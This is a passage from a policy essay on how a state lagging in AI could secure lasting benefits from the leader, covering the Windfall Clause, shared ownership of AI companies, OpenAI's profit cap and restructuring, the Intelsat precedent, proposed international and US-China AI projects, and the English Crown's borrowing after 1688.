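Ownership would give the lagging party more lasting leverage than Ukraine had, which ended when it shipped its last warhead. If the lagging party owned a tenth of the leader's AI companies on the day it stopped competing, its stake would gain value as they grew, without relying on annual payments that the leader could skip. To go back on the deal, the leader would have to seize the stake in view of every other investor in the country.

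### The Windfall Clause

A company can promise part of its profits long before it earns them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away a share of any profits larger than any company has ever made. The amount owed depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper's sample schedule works like income tax brackets. The last column applies it to the paper's example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

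| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Payment on $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $24 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | $464 billion |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent | 0 |

The company owes about $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. If its profit reached a tenth of world output, it would owe 18 percent. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to leave the bottom bracket.

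Signing the clause costs a company little while such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe a fixed sum every year forever. The pledge would have cost the company about $650 million in 2019, using a discount rate of 10 percent a year. That is roughly 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015. The low cost also makes the clause lawful, because American directors must act in their company's interest and courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. A company that already expects a windfall would find the clause much more expensive and harder for its directors to justify.

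The contract would be with a fund or charity, which would receive the money. A guarantee could instead name the lagging party, which could then sue for payment itself.

O'Keefe and colleagues close several loopholes. Their contract would count profits hidden in a subsidiary, and if a company sold its AI to one that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. But *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, concedes that the clause probably cannot stop a company that deliberately ignores its legal obligations. In a variant that comes closer to ownership, the company would give a nonprofit bonds that turn into shares once the company's profits reach the windfall level, so the nonprofit would hold the bonds from the start.

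### When companies would sign, and whether they would pay

Companies might sign the pledge out of self-interest if it made the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this with an existing model of an AI race. Each company has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do, which slows it down. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. Enmity measures how much a company minds losing to a rival. At 0, it is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

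Suppose, to use invented values, that the leader is ahead by 0.25 and enmity is 0.5. The leader cannot be very careful, because its rival will cut corners to overtake it. In the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 50 percent.

Now suppose both companies pledge 56 percent of the prize to causes they value four fifths as much as keeping the money. The gap between winning and losing shrinks, so the rival has less reason to take risks, and the leader can then choose to be completely safe. If keeping the whole prize is worth 1, the leader can now count on about 0.89 instead of an even chance of 1 or nothing.

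Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from such a pledge in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They assume that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it. They also compare signing before anyone knows who is ahead with signing afterwards. Once the companies know their positions, the leader would like a weaker pledge but usually still prefers the original to none, which is why Bova and colleagues call the pledge credible.

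This is a narrower kind of credibility than a guarantee needs. In the example, once the leader has won without a disaster, it gets 1 if it keeps everything and 0.89 if it pays. The model does not include the choice of whether to pay, though Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. The clause is also less useful to a leader that is far ahead. When its lead is at least as large as enmity, the leader can already be completely safe, so the pledge costs it money without making it safer.

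### Selling shares to rivals

The lagging party could buy shares in the leader's companies now instead of waiting for a windfall. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop advanced AI under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide. In the fullest version, a single American company would lead, and even rival governments could buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20 percent.

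Bostrom favors ownership partly because courts, investors and governments have long experience with property rights, while a new international body would have to earn their trust. Foreign owners would have a stake in the company's success, and powerful people in the leader's own country would lose money if the government seized it. The plan could also start quickly, because anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in several companies that develop AI or supply the chips.

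He also argues that it would be fairer than a project run by the American government, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of humanity who live elsewhere. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts such a project at 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal. Most people in a lagging country would benefit only if their government or pension fund bought shares for them.

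Bostrom expects investors to worry about expropriation, which means a government taking private property, so he suggests several protections:

- The American government could promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.
- The company could hold patents and other rights through foreign subsidiaries, as oil and mining companies do in politically risky countries.
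- It could keep some of its data centers and copies of its models abroad, where the American government could not easily reach them.

He does not expect all this to stop a rival like China from building its own AI. Even if China owned many American shares and trusted the United States to respect its ownership, it might fear that Washington would withhold the best systems, or that a growing economic gap would become a military one. But he thinks wide ownership might make rivals race less urgently, and might persuade them to stop if racing came to look extremely dangerous.

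He has answered some of the objections that critics have raised in online discussions. One is that even the American government may be unable to bind itself to respect foreign owners, while China restricts foreign investment and tightly controls its companies. He replies that this makes the plan harder to adopt but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still expect the United States to honor its debts. But those investors are trusting a government that needs to keep borrowing, and a leader with a decisive strategic advantage may not need to.

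Another objection is that the plan would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for taking risks with everyone's lives. One critic says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to those risks. Bostrom answers that governments should hesitate to confiscate gains made under the existing rules but could tax the largest ones more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. A rate near 100 percent would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with the plan.

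If the leader raised its tax on company profits from 21 percent to 60 percent, it would halve the owners' after-tax profits without taking any of their shares. A treaty protecting foreign shareholders would therefore need to limit taxes as well as ban seizure.

Critics also object that wide ownership would do nothing about AI that escapes human control and would not help bring about a pause in development. He says governments could combine wide ownership with safety rules, but accepts that a pause would require a different plan. A lagging party that wants to slow the race should also prefer to buy shares from existing investors, because buying new shares gives the leader's company more money to spend on research.

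### Public funds

A state can buy part of the AI industry without a special agreement. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies on average, including the big American technology companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. These funds paid for their stakes, and nobody asked their governments to give up AI development in return.

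In 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies contribute shares to a public fund. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving the American government 5 percent of the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers might contribute similar stakes, though it was unclear whether they would agree. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent of the company was worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Buying the 20 percent that Bostrom would allow a rival government would have cost about $170 billion.

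The shares would carry no votes, according to *Sada je stigla brojka* in the Croatian magazine Bug. The model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The article suggests that OpenAI wanted to ease regulatory pressure while keeping control of the company, and asks who would keep the government's roles as owner and regulator separate.

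The American government already owns shares in some technology companies. In August 2025 it took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and Avcioglu reports that President Trump later said he should have asked for more. Trump also called government stakes in the AI giants "a beautiful thing" that would make Americans partners in the industry. The gains from all these plans would go to Americans. A similar fund could hold shares for a lagging country, but the leader's government would have to explain to its voters why foreigners should receive the shares.

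### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise much like the Windfall Clause and replaced it within seven years. It began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that the nonprofit would own everything above that. TechCrunch explained at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect. OpenAI expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors and employees if it succeeded.

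The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors had to accept in writing that its mission came before their returns. But OpenAI said in the announcement that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes." The following year, Irpan (2020) asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* what would stop OpenAI from moving further toward being an ordinary business.

OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately, and in 2021 Altman said that new caps were single-digit multiples of the investment, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The lower caps improved the nonprofit's prospects, but in 2023 the press reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would grow to more than 600 times after ten years and about 3,800 times after twenty, so the nonprofit would have to wait for ever larger profits.

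Then new investors pressed OpenAI to drop the caps altogether. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that in late 2024 they put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional structure without caps. The investors could therefore threaten to demand repayment, while the public, which was supposed to benefit from the cap, had no comparable threat. Under American law, private citizens usually cannot sue to make a charity serve its purpose, so that job falls mainly to state attorneys general.

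OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new company that does not cap investors' profits. Microsoft received about 27 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's announcement did not include the number of shares.

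Whether the public gained depends largely on how rich OpenAI becomes. In the table below, investors and employees can receive a total of up to $1 trillion (an invented figure) under the caps, and the new column leaves out the warrant.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
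| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

If OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, the nonprofit does better with shares than with its earlier claim to profits above the cap. But the shares would be worth far less than that claim if OpenAI transforms the world economy, which is the outcome the cap was designed for. A larger warrant could narrow the gap.

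The attorneys general and OpenAI presented the recapitalization as a gain for the public. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said the state had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the nonprofit remained in control and now had a direct path to major resources. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth about $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025 percent of the value of those holdings. The Foundation has promised to give $25 billion, but so far the public's gain is almost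 entirely in shares the Foundation has not sold.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its control. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the deal, notes that all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second of those two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreement with California. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describes a special Class N share that lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its entire 26 percent stake. But this control benefits the public only if the directors are willing to put the mission ahead of the company's investors.

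Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

The change makes more sense for the public if the cap would probably have failed anyway. At a total payout of $10 trillion, shares certain to keep their value would be worth more to the public than the cap if the cap had less than a 29 percent chance of surviving. An estimate that low is not absurd, because OpenAI had reserved the right to change the structure and its investors wanted the cap gone. But the public received a smaller claim because the original one was poorly protected. A lagging party that holds a promise the leader can revise should expect the same pressure.

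### Microsoft's clause

Microsoft faced the opposite risk in its contract with OpenAI. When it invested $1 billion in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of artificial general intelligence (Fortune, 2019), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built such a system, and that decision would effectively end the partnership. The limit was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the nonprofit's control, but it left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's judgment of a vague threshold.

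The October 2025 deal gave Microsoft firmer terms. Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached the threshold. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. It would also keep some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after the threshold was reached. In April 2026 the companies revised the contract again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress.

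The new terms removed an uncertainty that had complicated OpenAI's plans to restructure and raise money. They gave the public an outside check on a decision that OpenAI had previously controlled, but removed some of the separation between the most powerful technology and a commercial partner. Microsoft got better protection than the public did because OpenAI needed its money, computing power and agreement. A lagging party that wants dates and an outside judge in its contract should insist on them while the leader still needs something from it.

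### Dilution

Even an owner whose shares are safe can end up with a smaller part of the company when it issues new shares. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares on the stock market. If OpenAI issued new shares five times, and each issue made up a tenth of the enlarged total, a 26 percent stake would fall to about 15 percent.

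Dilution does no immediate harm if new investors pay a fair price. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, and the lagging party owns 20 of them. If the company sells 25 more shares at 10 each, it is worth 1,250. The lagging party now owns 16 percent instead of 20, but its shares are still worth 200. It will get a smaller part of later gains, though the new money may make those gains larger.

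A leader could instead cheat by issuing shares cheaply to its friends. If the company sold 100 new shares at 1 each, it would be worth 1,100 and have 200 shares. The lagging party's 20 shares would be worth only 110, and the buyers would gain at its expense. A guarantee therefore needs to forbid cheap issues and give the lagging party the right to buy enough of each new issue to keep its percentage. If the lagging party cannot afford to do so, it could ask for free shares whenever its stake falls below an agreed level.

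These rules do not help if the profits appear somewhere else. The leader could move its best AI systems to another company, or to a military laboratory that makes no profit. The company could also reinvest all its profits and never pay a dividend. The contract would have to cover related companies and government projects, set a minimum payout, and let an outside auditor check the accounts.

### Who protects the owners

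Shares are secure only while the state whose courts enforce them respects them. During the First World War the United States seized German companies' American property, including Bayer's American business, which it auctioned in 1918. Congress had authorized the seizures, so they were legal under American law. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Both cases involved a rival's property at a time of conflict or deep distrust, which is when a lagging party would most need its shares.

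A lagging party can reduce this risk by selling some of its shares before the leader's advantage becomes decisive and buying assets it can keep at home. It would give up some later gains, but the earlier calculation showed how much a modest secure amount can reduce its need to trust the leader. The contract should permit these sales from the start, because a leader planning to seize the shares would want to block them.

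Bostrom's main reply is that expropriation would also hurt investors in the leader's own country. These investors might fear that the government would take their property next, and they would use their political influence to stop the expropriation. A government that held shares through a public fund would have money at risk too.

This reply gets weaker as the foreign stake grows. Suppose the lagging party owns 10 percent of a company worth 10,000, and citizens of the leading state own the rest. Seizing the stake gains the leader's side 1,000. If the seizure frightens investors and the other 9,000 loses more than about 11 percent of its value, the leader's side loses overall. If the lagging party owns 30 percent, the remaining 7,000 would have to lose more than about 43 percent. A stake large enough to persuade a rival to stop racing is therefore also more tempting to seize than a small one.

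Investors might not be frightened if the government took only the rival's shares. American shareholders in 1918 had little reason to think that they would be treated as Bayer was. The lagging party would be safer if it invested through large funds that also held the savings of Americans and their allies, because seizing its part would then disrupt theirs. But the leader could still order the funds to identify the foreign owner and stop paying it. A leader with a decisive advantage might also need private investment so little that it could tolerate a fall in share prices, or it might compensate its own citizens from what it had taken.

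## Sharing control through a joint project

A say in the leader's project may protect a lagging party better than payments, because the leader could become powerful enough to stop paying, and a veto might prevent it from gaining that power. If an AI company planned to give its newest model to the army, a shareholder might learn of this only from the news, but a partner with engineers in the data center and a vote on how the project uses its models could learn of the plan beforehand and perhaps block it.

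### How the United States shared its satellites

The United States launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and was well ahead of every other country in the field, but it chose to share ownership. In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, Congress made it national policy to build a commercial system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries." The act created a private company, Comsat, to carry this out. Two years later the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, an international organization, to own the satellites, with Comsat as its manager.

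The United States could have built the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other country had signed. But Washington chose to share control, mostly for reasons other than allied pressure. It was losing the space race and wanted a quick success to impress developing countries, which would have been less impressed by a system imposed on them. It also wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that served mainly rich countries. And it needed other states to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

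Each member's share of the costs, ownership and votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its telephone traffic. The founding terms are in the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966).

| Founding members, 1964 | Share of ownership and votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61 percent |
| Britain | 8.4 percent |
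| France and West Germany | 6.1 percent each |
| Other European states | 9.9 percent in total |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 percent in total |

Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but the shares listed in the treaty add up to 100 percent only if it is 61 percent. Later members could together take at most 17 percent, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent (0.83 × 61).

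The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. But on 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, it needed another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5, so some Europeans had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to the 8.5 points those three countries held, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. According to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously.

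Partners could also see what Comsat was doing. Comsat had to give their representatives the information they needed, and technicians nominated by the members could help assess satellite designs. Members could use inventions from jointly funded work in the shared system without paying royalties. The treaty excluded rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads, from this rule. The exclusion mattered later, when France and West Germany wanted to launch their own communications satellite, Symphonie. The United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially, which helped persuade European governments to develop the Ariane rocket.

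### The renegotiation of 1969 to 1971

European governments accepted American control because they had no good alternative: they considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. By negotiating as a bloc, they gained access to American know-how, some influence over decisions, and a promise that the members would negotiate permanent terms later. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink by then.

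The talks opened in Washington in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise the following year, and the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) limited each member to 40 percent of the votes on the governing board, however much it used the satellites. A substantive decision required either two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the approval of all but three governors, whatever their voting shares. On a board of 20, the other governors could overrule the United States unless at least three of them sided with it. The agreement also required Comsat to hand over management by 1979.

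The United States could have blocked the new terms, because it held more than half of the shares and the old terms stayed in force until members holding two thirds accepted the replacements. It gave up its majority anyway, which shows that a leading state can keep a promise to share power later. But the United States still needed the other members as customers, and owning satellites would not have let it dominate them. Forethought acknowledges that a leader in AI might be less willing to give up control if its dominance were growing.

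The members owned Intelsat jointly until 2001, when they privatized it. By then, competition and the end of the Cold War had weakened the case for joint ownership. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* leaves the states with a supervisory body that checks whether the private company still serves the whole world without discrimination.

### Intelsat for AGI

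Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. But the plan includes a draft treaty, so a negotiator can check how each clause would work.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. Members would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to train any model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its models, with training runs perhaps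 three to ten times larger than otherwise.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15 percent in total | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10 percent in total | Not clearly specified |
| Later investors | 23 percent in total | Countries only, not companies |

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty adds the choice of company to this list and says that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person.

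The count of founders is essential to protecting the partners, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale, countries would hold the other 77 percent, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5 percent. The United States could then make even major decisions alone. With the count of founders, any four founders could block such a decision.

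Partners would also have less influence over construction than Intelsat's members had. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include budgets or the size of training runs. The United States could therefore order a much more powerful model, and its partners could object only when it wanted to deploy the model. The draft does not define deployment, so the United States might argue that using a model inside its own laboratories, to design weapons or a better model, does not count.

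Non-member countries that did not train large models or attack members would be in good standing. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10 percent of equity. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Half of the 10 percent would be divided equally among countries and half according to population, so China would get about 0.9 percent of all the equity. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 units, a state with a 30 percent chance of winning the race should accept a share of that size only if it estimated q at more than about 61 percent.

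China would not gain a veto by joining. The nine founders would hold 67 percent of the equity, just over two thirds. Even if China bought all the equity for sale and every other country sided with it, the founders could outvote them.

Like Intelsat's founding agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's smaller members could expect their bargaining position to improve before the renegotiation, but members of an AI project might have to renegotiate just after the host had gained a decisive strategic advantage. Partners should therefore insist on keeping their vetoes until they agree to replace them.

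### How the project would look from Beijing

Forethought recognizes that leaving China out could lead to a race or conflict. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and its own system, Intersputnik, remained small. But the Soviet Union had little reason to compete, because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. China would have a much stronger reason to compete with a project that aimed to get decisively ahead and might cut it off from the best chips.

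Allied vetoes would reassure China only if they cut the chance of misuse by a larger factor than the project raised the chance of American dominance. As an invented example, suppose China sees a 25 percent chance that the United States, acting alone, will gain a decisive advantage, and a 60 percent chance that it would then misuse that advantage, for a combined risk of 15 percent. If pooling allied resources raised the chance of an advantage to 50 percent and vetoes cut the chance of misuse to 45 percent, the combined risk would rise to 22.5 percent. That exceeds the 20 percent that a rival could tolerate in the earlier example of preventive war.

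China might also doubt that the vetoes would protect it, since all the founders would be American allies or close partners.

### A laboratory shared by rivals

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib propose a joint project that includes both rivals. They argue that neither country will give up AI as it might give up missiles, because AI's civilian benefits are too valuable. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could share its best model and let its rival catch up at once. However, the leader might secretly keep a better model for itself.

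Their solution is to make the shared laboratory the best in the world. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. Each country would receive its own version of every model, adjusted to its politics and values. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies as its rival would still dominate.

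This is a much stronger guarantee for a lagging party than a minority vote, because the party would still have the latest shared model and the chips to run it if the partnership collapsed. But the leader would give up most of its advantage. When Goldstein and Salib first made the case for cooperation, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), a new Chinese model had just matched recent American ones. The gap is wider in late 2026, so Washington would give up more by offering an equal division.

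The plan also depends on neither side running a better laboratory in secret. A government could send its second-best researchers to the joint project, learn from the other side's best and use what it learned at home. Goldstein and Salib expect the joint laboratory's money and talent to keep it ahead, but they do not explain how either side would detect a hidden competitor. They also do not say where the data centers would be.

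Rivals have worked together on narrower technical problems. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of checking limits on nuclear explosions. They shared measurements, whereas a joint laboratory would share the most valuable technology either country had. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel."

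### Making it costly to leave

European governments tried to make war impractical by sharing control of the industries each would need to fight one. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common authority, so that war between them would be "materially impossible." The European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with six members, and its High Authority could make binding decisions and fine companies that disobeyed. American troops and a shared fear of the Soviet Union also helped keep the peace, so it is hard to say how much the Community contributed.

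Later integration made leaving expensive but still possible. Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union and left in 2020, although its official budget forecaster expected the new trading terms to reduce productivity by about 4 percent in the long run. Britain had kept its own currency and army, which made leaving easier.

A weaker member may find it hardest to leave. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a new loan, but the government accepted similar terms about a week later. Greece used the euro, and its banks had closed before the vote, after the European Central Bank stopped increasing their emergency funding.

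A lagging party should therefore merge functions that the leader would struggle to replace, while keeping its own backup for any it would need itself. An AI project could train models in the United States but rely on partners to make its chips, maintain its machines and run some of its software. A host that broke away would need time to rebuild those functions, though less time as AI improved.

### Noticing misuse without spreading secrets

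A partner can use a veto only if it knows there is something to block. When the United States founded Intelsat, governments had been managing communications networks for at least half a century and employed people who understood them. Forethought notes that governments have far less experience with AI. A partner might receive a thousand pages of test results and be unable to tell that the host had tested a weaker version of the model. It would need its own engineers inside the project, with the right to choose tests and examine records of what the project's computers were running.

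Those engineers could also steal or leak what they saw. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects that a joint project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and thinks this alone might make it undesirable. Forethought suggests giving a few founders full technical access and later members less. That reduces the risk of leaks, but later members must then rely on the founders to notice misuse. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two rivals, because their plan requires both to advance together. Leaks to terrorists or a third government would still be dangerous.

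### If the host seizes the data centers

Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, whose government could send troops to seize it. To guard against this, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would have to agree to decrypt them. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches that could shut the data centers down.

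Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use. A data center normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and the host's engineers could copy it then. A kill switch has to keep working after soldiers enter the building, and a host planning a seizure would try to disconnect the switch first.

Deciding who should control the switch is also hard. Suppose each of the eight partners independently has a 2 percent chance per year (another invented number) of using it by mistake or as a threat. If any one of them could shut the project down, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 15 percent a year. Requiring three partners to act together would almost eliminate that risk, but the host could then defeat the switch by winning over six of them. In a milder version, which the United States might find easier to accept, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only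 its own.

| Partner's right | What it would be worth after a seizure |
|---|---|
| Votes, vetoes and a share of profits | Nothing, unless the host still needed the partners |
| Engineers inside the project | An early warning, and the knowledge they took home |
| Part of the decryption key | Useful only if the host had no decrypted copy |
| A kill switch | Useful only if it still worked, and using it would also end the partner's own benefits |
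| Control of essential supplies | Useful until the host replaced them |
| Data centers on the partner's soil | Useful if the partner had a model to run and could defend them |
| A full copy of the model, with chips at home to run it | Useful at once, but less so as the host's models improved |

The rights that survived would be worth more if the partners acted together. If the host seized half of the project's 100 units of computing power, the eight partners would hold 50 units as a group but only about 6 each on average. They should therefore agree in advance to combine their data centers if the host broke away, and each should keep a recent copy of the model that it could run without the host's permission. The United States would probably resist giving out such copies, since Forethought's plan encrypts the weights to prevent anyone from using them alone. But a partner should usually prefer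 a working copy in its own country to a few more votes.

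## Binding a state through its own institutions

If a host government seized a joint project's data centers, the foreign partners could do little to stop it. The government's own legislature, courts and taxpayers might do more, because it needs them every year. A government can make its promises more believable by giving these groups the power to stop it from breaking its word, a form of self-binding. It loses some freedom, but others may then lend to it, ally with it or disarm on terms they would otherwise refuse.

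### How the English Crown became a good borrower

In 1617 King James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders got their money back only in 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) lists four such forced loans between 1604 and 1625, and the Crown broke the terms of all of them. The lenders could not rely on the courts, because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

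In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William and Mary. North and Weingast argue that the new arrangements made the Crown's promises to lenders believable. Only Parliament could raise taxes, and it could audit how the king spent them. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside a specific tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying the Bank, the Bank would have to stop paying out, which would cut off the government's current borrowing.

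| Years | Government debt | Interest rate on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1 million | 6 to 30 percent, for short loans only |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million | 8 to 14 percent |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3 percent |
| 1720–21 | £54 million | 5 percent |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3 percent |

The Crown gained a great deal by giving up the power to cheat its lenders. The interest on £1 million borrowed at 14 percent would cover the interest on almost £4.7 million borrowed at 3 percent, and William could afford a major war against France.

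The interest rate lenders charge also shows how far they trust the borrower. Suppose a lender can safely earn 5 percent elsewhere. If it sees a 10 percent chance each year of losing everything, it has to charge about 17 percent, but if it sees a 1 percent chance, about 6 percent is enough. A leader in AI could likewise issue tradable claims on its promised payments. If their price fell sharply, the lagging party could take this as a warning that q was falling, perhaps while it could still respond.

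### What the critics changed

Historians dispute how much of this the Revolution explains. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. Britain also paid no less to borrow than European states that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

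Pincus and Robinson point out in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* that few of the rules were new. Parliament had abolished the king's special courts in 1641 and had audited royal spending before. The Declaration of Rights called only for Parliaments to meet "frequently," yet Parliament has met every year since 1689. Pincus and Robinson agree that the Revolution was a turning point, but they attribute this more to a change in political practice than to new law.

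Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, answers much of this criticism. He argues that lenders who distrust a ruler mostly lend less or for shorter periods rather than charge more, because a higher rate would give the ruler more reason to default, so the amount they lend is a better test of their trust than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715.

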